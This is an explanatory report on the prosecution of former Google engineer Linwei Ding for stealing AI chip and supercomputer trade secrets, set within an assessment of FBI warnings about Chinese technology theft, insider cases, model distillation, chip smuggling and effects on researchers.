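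Google noticed when Ding uploaded another 66 files from China in early December 2023. Some contained information about employees, and the company suspected that he might be planning to leave and poach colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed an affidavit stating that he had permanently deleted all non-public Google information in his possession, and Fuller closed the case. Ding had taken the call from China, where it was one in the morning. At his request, a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google building on three days that week, including the day of the call, to make it appear that he was in California.

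Ding still had the earlier files. He downloaded them to his personal computer later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and on 26 December he gave notice.

Google learned of the Beijing pitch from a tip on about 29 December. It locked Ding's laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads going back to May 2022. Its systems had recorded the theft, but nobody had examined the records. On 8 December, when Ding was already a suspect, Google had accepted his written promise without searching the same history. A search then would probably have exposed him three weeks earlier.

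The company told the FBI within days. Agents broke down Ding's door at six in the morning on 6 January, the day before his flight, and took his devices and passport. A week later they searched his online accounts and found the files.

### What the files covered

Most of the charged material concerned how to make thousands of chips work as one computer. A large AI model does not fit on a single chip, so engineers split its training across many. The chips must constantly exchange results, and if the connections are slow or the work is poorly divided, expensive hardware sits idle.

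The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three concerned the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google designs for training and running AI models. They covered the chip's internal components, the machines and systems Google builds around it, and the software that assigns work to it. Two more covered the equivalent machines and software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company. The last two covered a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software for it.

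None of the seven categories covered a trained model's weights, and a rival with these files would still have needed chips, data and engineers. But prosecutors told the jury that the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The GPU and networking material was probably the most useful to him, because he and Yuan had planned to acquire many chips, preferably from Nvidia, rather than manufacture copies of Google's.

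Several totals for the stolen files have circulated since 2024. They count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's first personal account, by the prosecutors' count of March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Files in the same account, by their count of February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything he uploaded between spring 2022 and spring 2023, by their count at trial |
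| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 66 files | The separate upload of December 2023 that Google noticed |

Both indictments give the same dates for the uploads, so the rising totals do not mean that prosecutors discovered a longer theft. The often-cited figure of "more than 2,000 pages" fits the 105 documents, which are about one in twelve of those he took.

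### From four charges to fourteen

A federal grand jury indicted Ding on 5 March 2024 on four counts of theft of trade secrets. Attorney General Merrick Garland announced the case the next day at an American Bar Association conference, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. Wray also commented publicly on the case. At this stage prosecutors alleged that Ding had secretly worked with two Chinese companies, but they did not charge him with intending to help the Chinese government.

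They added that accusation on 4 February 2025, shortly after Wray left office. The new indictment contained seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets. The evidence it listed for a link to the state consisted of three documents from late 2023:

- a presentation of 17 November that cited Chinese government policies on AI and went to potential investors;
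- Ding's application to a talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power;
- a company memo of 14 December about selling to government agencies, universities and other bodies under state control.

Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria indicated that he would probably let them stand, but said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later ruled that the economic espionage statute does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft.

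### The trial

The trial opened on 12 January 2026 in San Francisco. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). They said Google and the government were turning the company's employment rules into criminal law. They described Ding as a habitual note-taker who wanted to remember his work and who, like many in Silicon Valley, had planned a startup before leaving a large employer.

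To show that the charged information was secret, prosecutors said that Google restricted access to employees whose jobs required it and that every employee signed a confidentiality agreement. The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they considered trade secrets.

The defence also stressed that Ding had not used the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anybody, or even opened the notes after uploading them. This matters in judging the harm to Google, but it is a weak defence to the theft charges, which depend on intent, not on whether the plan succeeded. Ding also hid a second job from Google and had a colleague scan his badge, which made it difficult to accept that he only wanted a few notes to jog his memory.

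The prosecutor Casey Boome told the jury that Ding's crime was to take technology that was not his, build a business on it and offer to help a foreign government build the same thing. Boome said it was legal to leave Google to start a company in China and to want China to succeed. On 29 January, after deliberating for about a day, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

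In February Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to overturn the verdict. Law360 reported in June that he had rejected their claim that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. On 29 June he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But on 20 August he entered a judgment of acquittal on all seven espionage counts, ruling that the evidence could not support the jury's guilty verdicts.

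His reasoning depended on Ding's state of mind at the time of the theft. The thefts in the indictment took place between June 2022 and April 2023, but Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies began the following autumn. In November 2023 Ding reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was willing to invest 10 million yuan. The next day he met officials of a government-backed technology zone in Chongqing. His Beijing slides listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank among his prospective customers.

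Prosecutors replied that jurors could infer Ding's earlier intent from his conduct in the autumn. Boome argued that Ding might have planned to work with the state as early as May 2022, and that it would be "remarkable" to say no rational juror could think so. Judge Chhabria called this "too great a leap" at a hearing in May, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The record of Ding's business supports the judge's view. Ding was working for a startup backed by Ant Group, a payments company, while he was uploading the files, and in April 2023 he was pitching to venture capital firms. He began courting state bodies after those firms had turned him down.

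The prosecutors' better argument concerned December 2023, when Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. By then he was plainly seeking state customers, so if the download was itself a theft, he had the intent when he committed it. Chhabria doubted that moving files could count as stealing them again. The statute gave prosecutors some support, since it lists downloading a secret without permission and possessing a stolen one alongside the original taking. But they had dated every espionage count in their indictment to before May 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that in June Chhabria also told them they had never presented the download to the jury as the theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said a few sentences at trial could have fixed the problem.

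Chhabria also found the autumn evidence unconvincing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. In Chhabria's view, Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

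The acquittal is consistent with Chhabria's 2025 ruling that prosecutors did not need to show a Chinese official was behind the theft. They still had to show what Ding intended when he took the files, and Chhabria concluded that they had not. He called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime, according to Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*.

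A better-prepared case could still succeed under the decision. Prosecutors could avoid the gap in time by showing that a thief was already courting state customers when he took the files. They might still have to persuade a court that selling a service to a government agency counts as using the stolen secret to benefit the government. Chhabria's remark about making money casts some doubt on that argument.

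### The sentence

Chhabria had left Ding free after the verdict, finding him neither dangerous nor likely to flee. On 1 September 2026 he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives as $25,000.

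Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he had intended to cause any. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they cited the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup going. Chhabria's sentence was harsher than they wanted, but it was a small fraction of the ten-year maximum for each theft count.

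The sentence was also shorter than the one another judge gave Anthony Levandowski in 2020. Levandowski, who later became an executive at Uber, had stolen confidential information from Google's self-driving car programme, and no foreign state was involved. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and received 18 months, with a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. In the US Department of Justice's *United States’ Sentencing Memo* (2020), prosecutors had recommended 27 months.

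Ding did not receive the longer of the two sentences, even though he went to trial and lost on seven theft counts, and a guilty plea usually earns a shorter sentence. Two cases before different judges cannot establish a pattern, but nothing in them suggests that a court will punish a theft from Google more severely because the thief planned to use the material in China.

### Sanctions and appeals

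On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. They were Ding's business, Zhisuan, and its backers: MiraclePlus's management company, two MiraclePlus venture funds and a firm that one of those funds owned. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in them or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. A State Department spokesman, Tommy Pigott, said the sanctions followed the investigations of Ding by the Justice Department and the FBI. Rongshu, which had courted Ding when the uploads began, was not among the five.

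The 2023 law applies to foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. It does not require a benefit to a foreign government, so the acquittal did not prevent its use. But the case against MiraclePlus looks weaker than the case against Zhisuan. MiraclePlus had financed a company whose founder was advertising his ability to copy Google's platform, which should have prompted questions. Yet prosecutors also portrayed MiraclePlus as one of Ding's victims, deceived by a false reference, and charged nobody there with a crime.

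Ding was appealing his conviction when the sanctions came, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal, but the Justice Department had not said in August whether it would, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. If they do, the appeals court would have to decide, as Chhabria did, whether any reasonable jury could have found that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state when he took the files.

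## How far the record supports the warnings, and what they cost

Linwei Ding did much of what Wray had warned about when he copied a leading AI company's secrets and tried to build a business on them in China. But a single case cannot show how common such thefts are, and Wray relied mainly on the number of open FBI investigations as evidence of their frequency.

### Wray's figures

Wray gave the July 2020 figures below in his speech at the Hudson Institute. The other figures appeared in The Washington Times (2019), the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021), a House Homeland Security Committee document (2025), CBS News' *Global intelligence leaders warn against China's technology theft* and a WCBE radio broadcast.

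| Date | Wray's figure |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | More than 1,000 investigations into intellectual property theft leading back to Beijing |
| July 2020 | A new China-related counterintelligence case about every 10 hours; economic espionage cases linked to China up about 1,300 percent in a decade |
| April 2021 | About 2,000 economic espionage cases tied to the Chinese government, up 1,300 percent in a few years |
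| January 2022 | Over 2,000 investigations into Chinese theft of information and technology; a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours |
| October 2023 | About 2,000 active investigations into Chinese theft of information |
| January 2024 | China-related investigations up about 1,300 percent; at one recent point, a new one every 12 hours |

The number of theft investigations roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021 and then levelled off. Wray kept citing the same 1,300 percent increase in cases for more than three years, although the period it covered kept changing, and by 2024 he said it had happened over "I don't know how many years". An increase of that size means 14 times as many cases, so a caseload of 2,000 would have grown from about 140. The earlier number may have been so low because China stole less then, or because the FBI was hardly looking.

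The hourly rates cover more than technology theft, because counterintelligence also includes spying on the government and the harassment of dissidents. In July 2020 Wray said that almost half of the FBI's nearly 5,000 counterintelligence cases related to China. That was more than twice the number of technology theft cases he had cited that February. Counting every new case as a technology theft would therefore have overestimated the problem.

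An open investigation shows that the FBI has a suspicion worth checking. Agents can start a preliminary investigation based on an allegation. A full one requires specific facts that point to a possible crime or security threat, but far less evidence than a jury would need to convict. Some suspicions turn out to be wrong. In other cases the suspect is probably guilty but out of reach, such as Xudong Yao, a software engineer who, according to American authorities, fled to China with the source code for a locomotive control system. An investigation that ends without charges can still do some good if agents warn a company in time. Wray did not say how many cases ended in each way.

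A December 2025 law requires the FBI to tell congressional committees each year how many China counterintelligence cases are active and how many it opened. Those numbers will not show how the cases ended either.

### Charges and convictions

Prosecutors have brought far fewer cases than the FBI has opened. *§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA* (2020), a chapter in a law book, counts 18 prosecutions for economic espionage and 188 for theft of trade secrets between 1996 and 2019. In 2018 and 2019, when Wray was citing about 1,000 investigations, there were four prosecutions for economic espionage and 16 for theft, including cases with no link to China. The count omits thefts that prosecutors charged under other laws, such as wire fraud and computer hacking laws.

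*Trial of Houston businessman stirs debate over U.S. crackdown* (Hsu and Nakashima, 2019) reports only 22 prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 2013 to April 2019. The figure comes from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a Syracuse University project that compiles Justice Department data. The law book's count for a similar period is more than twice as high, but by either count, prosecutors brought only a handful of cases a year.

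The charges support Wray's emphasis on China. Justice Department officials told Hsu and Nakashima that more than 90 percent of indictments since 2011 alleging economic espionage for a state involved China, as did more than two-thirds of trade secret cases. They acknowledged that not every case included proof that Beijing had directed the theft. The figures also partly reflect where the FBI chose to look.

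The record in universities was weaker. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2021 that the China Initiative had produced 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions in almost three years. According to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, a November 2020 government report had counted three convictions in academic cases, none for economic espionage.

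Prosecutors brought 18 economic espionage cases up to 2019, fewer than one a year, and such cases often fail. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants more of them, concedes that they succeed less often than cases under similar statutes because prosecutors struggle to prove that defendants intended to benefit Beijing. FDD suggested in February 2026 that Ding's conviction might be a turning point, but six months later the judge threw out the espionage counts.

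Prosecutors have a better chance when they catch someone who works for the Chinese state. In November 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet engine technology from American aviation companies, and he received 20 years in prison. His conviction is much better evidence of a state campaign than any number of open investigations, though the case concerned aviation, not AI.

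The Pangang case shows that prosecutors may not succeed even when the defendant is state-owned. They alleged that Chinese officials had enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, to obtain DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Liew signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies in the state-owned Pangang Group. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors had also charged the companies in 2012, in the first economic espionage case against an enterprise owned by the Chinese government. The two sides then spent years litigating whether prosecutors had properly delivered the summons and whether the companies had immunity as part of a foreign state.

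The companies' trial finally began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dropped the charges "with prejudice", so it cannot bring them again. It gave no reason, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, which points to the difficulty of proving decades-old conduct that crossed borders. A missing link to the state is a less likely explanation here than in Ding's case, because the alleged customers were state-owned.

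Cases against people of Chinese descent have also failed more often than others. Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* summarises a study of 253 cases from 1996 to 2021 that inferred defendants' ethnicity from their names. Defendants with Chinese names were 13.2 percent more likely than others to have their cases end in dismissal or acquittal, and those who went to prison served an average of 12.5 months longer. An earlier study of 136 cases, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, found a larger gap in innocence rates but allowed for benign causes. One could be that cases are harder to win when prosecutors must prove a benefit to a foreign government. That would not explain failed cases in which prosecutors charged only ordinary theft.

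*Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions* (Ritti, 2026) reported in August that some members of Congress were considering changes to the wording of the 1996 act to make espionage easier to prove. Prosecutors can already take the simpler route of charging theft alone, even when they have some evidence that a foreign government was involved. The number of espionage charges therefore probably understates how often a state had some part in a theft.

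### Who was behind other insider cases

Chenguang Gong's case shows how serious a plain theft charge can be. Gong, an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship, joined a research company near Los Angeles in January 2023. Within four months he had copied more than 3,600 files to his own storage devices. The files included designs for space-based sensors that detect missile launches and for sensors that help aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. He pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets, and in November 2025 a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and fined him $100,000.

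Gong had a longer history with the Chinese state than Ding. From about 2014 to 2022 he applied repeatedly to Chinese talent programmes and stressed the military uses of what he offered to build. In a 2019 email he wrote that he had taken a risk by travelling to China for the programmes because he worked for an American military company. Yet he copied about half of the files after accepting a job with one of his employer's main competitors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* does not indicate that anyone in China received the files. Prosecutors argued at sentencing that the theft was part of a pattern of helping China's military, but they did not need to prove this to convict him.

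His sentence on one count was almost four times as long as Ding's on seven. The military value of the files probably explains much of the difference. The longer sentence did not require an economic espionage conviction.

The known insider cases at AI and chip companies since 2025 do not fit a single pattern. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that prosecutors allege he hid it inside toilet paper behind a television to capture confidential talk about the company's AI. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January (Constantin 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Nobody has yet shown that a foreign state or company was behind the device.

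In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken secrets about its chatbot Grok before accepting a job at OpenAI, an American rival. That same month, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from the chipmaker TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process. One had moved from TSMC to Tokyo Electron, an equipment supplier that is Japanese rather than Chinese.

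These cases are too few to show who commits most insider thefts, and a state may hide its role in a theft. But the cases give employers little reason to concentrate on staff with ties to China. In the xAI, TSMC and Gong cases, the person had found or was looking for another job, which is a more useful warning sign than nationality.

### Distillation and chip smuggling

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) called insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage. For AI, distillation and chip smuggling may now matter more.

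A company distils a rival's model by sending it a very large number of questions, recording the answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how their models' outputs can be used to build competitors.

In September 2026, the FBI and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side offered a measurement, and each had an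 interest in its answer. Still, the accused companies have working models on the market, whereas Ding never built a product from Google's files.

Most of Wray's advice would not have stopped distillation, because a rival can buy access as an ordinary customer. His advice to secure products is more useful, provided the company checks who its customers are and looks for accounts that send questions in bulk. Exchanging information would also help, because a distiller blocked by one company can move to another. The Next Web reported that the White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is close to what Wray had asked for.

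Chip smugglers need no secrets. They buy servers that American export controls keep from China and disguise where the machines are going. Prosecutors brought several large cases in 2026, all of them still allegations:

- In March, federal prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over at least $2.5 billion of servers. They allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector, according to Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*.
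- In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's advanced chips. They called a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).
- On 1 October, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles over more than $300 million of servers, as described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork, according to Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

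Wray's advice to investigate business partners could help an honest supplier spot a false buyer. It would have done less in the Super Micro and Taiwan cases, where prosecutors accused people inside the supply chain. Those companies needed someone independent of the sales staff to check where the servers ended up, and limits on access to confidential files would have made no difference.

The routes can reinforce one another. Ding's files would have been most useful to somebody who had already obtained thousands of AI chips. But Wray's advice applied most directly to Ding's theft.

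### The effect on researchers

The best-known study of how the campaign affected scientists is *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues. They tracked the employers that authors listed on more than 200 million scientific papers and found a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists leaving the United States for China. They also surveyed about 1,300 American faculty members of Chinese origin between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying for them.

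The survey cannot show how much of this fear the FBI caused. The respondents were volunteers, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer. Nobody had asked them the same questions before 2018. They had also just lived through the pandemic and a wave of anti-Asian violence, while Chinese universities were offering attractive jobs. But violence and foreign job offers do not easily explain why scientists avoided grants. One would expect them to do so after prosecutors had charged other scientists over grant disclosures.

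A second study used a comparison group. In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues examined the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere, especially when the researchers took each paper's influence into account. The decline was greater in fields where collaboration with China had been more common.

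Both groups had foreign collaborators, so the pandemic's general disruption of international research is a less convincing explanation for the difference. China's long border closure may still account for some of it. The study also concerns a health agency's investigations, which overlapped with the FBI's campaign but were distinct from it.

Wray answered that leaving research unprotected also has victims. He told CBS News that theft had "kitchen-table consequences" for American families. CBS gave the example of a wind turbine technology company that laid off nearly 700 workers after a Chinese company stole its secrets. In 2019 Wray called universities a "pipeline" for intellectual property and also objected that taxpayers had paid for the research.

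The lost jobs are a strong argument for prosecuting thieves, such as the Chinese company convicted in the turbine case, but a much weaker one for prosecuting a professor over an incomplete grant form. The public money argument fits the grant cases better, since an agency should know whether a foreign government is also paying for the work, but it does not require a criminal charge for every omission.

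Frightening researchers away can also defeat the purpose of the campaign, because their expertise leaves American universities and companies with them. An AI scientist who moves from California to Beijing can lawfully take years of experience and judgment about which experiments are worth trying, though not an employer's secret files.

### The FBI's outreach since January 2025

After Wray left, the FBI continued to warn companies about insiders but gave more attention to how foreign agents recruit them online. The FBI (2026) released a video on 23 March in which Roman Rozhavsky, who heads its Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, described the newer methods. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, a foreign intelligence officer poses as a consulting company, sometimes with an AI-generated identity, pays an employee for a harmless research paper, and then asks for confidential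 material. Other agents use stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, and accomplices in the United States provide computers to hide the agents' real location.

Rozhavsky repeated Wray's offer to work with companies. His warning is more practical than advice to look closely at foreign nationals, because it describes behaviour that an employee of any background can recognise and report.

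In June 2026 the authorities seized 13 websites of fake consulting companies, which supported Wray's account of the method. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department, FBI Disable 13 Websites Backed by Suspected Chinese Agents*, the recruiters used AI-generated photographs, offered large payments for reports and denied that any foreign government was involved. They mainly targeted current and former government employees with security clearances, so the case is weak evidence of how often foreign agents approach staff at AI companies.

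The FBI may have fewer people to follow up such warnings. Marcus says in *‘Patel needs to wake up’* that the Trump administration has reassigned thousands of agents to immigration cases, and former senior agents say this leaves the country more vulnerable to espionage. ITIF also concluded that changed priorities had weakened American counterintelligence. Steptoe, by contrast, sees a growing number of economic espionage prosecutions. Ordinary trade secret cases showed no obvious surge, with TRAC recording six prosecutions and three convictions for the fiscal year by August 2026.

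Some lawmakers want to bring back much of the China Initiative. Bills introduced in the House and Senate in 2025 would have the Justice Department again prioritize trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. The Senate bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) also covers Chinese theft from small businesses and investments by Chinese companies on American restriction lists. Those provisions would suit AI startups better than the grant cases did. The effect on university scientists would depend largely on whether prosecutors still had to weigh intent and materiality before charging anyone over a disclosure form.
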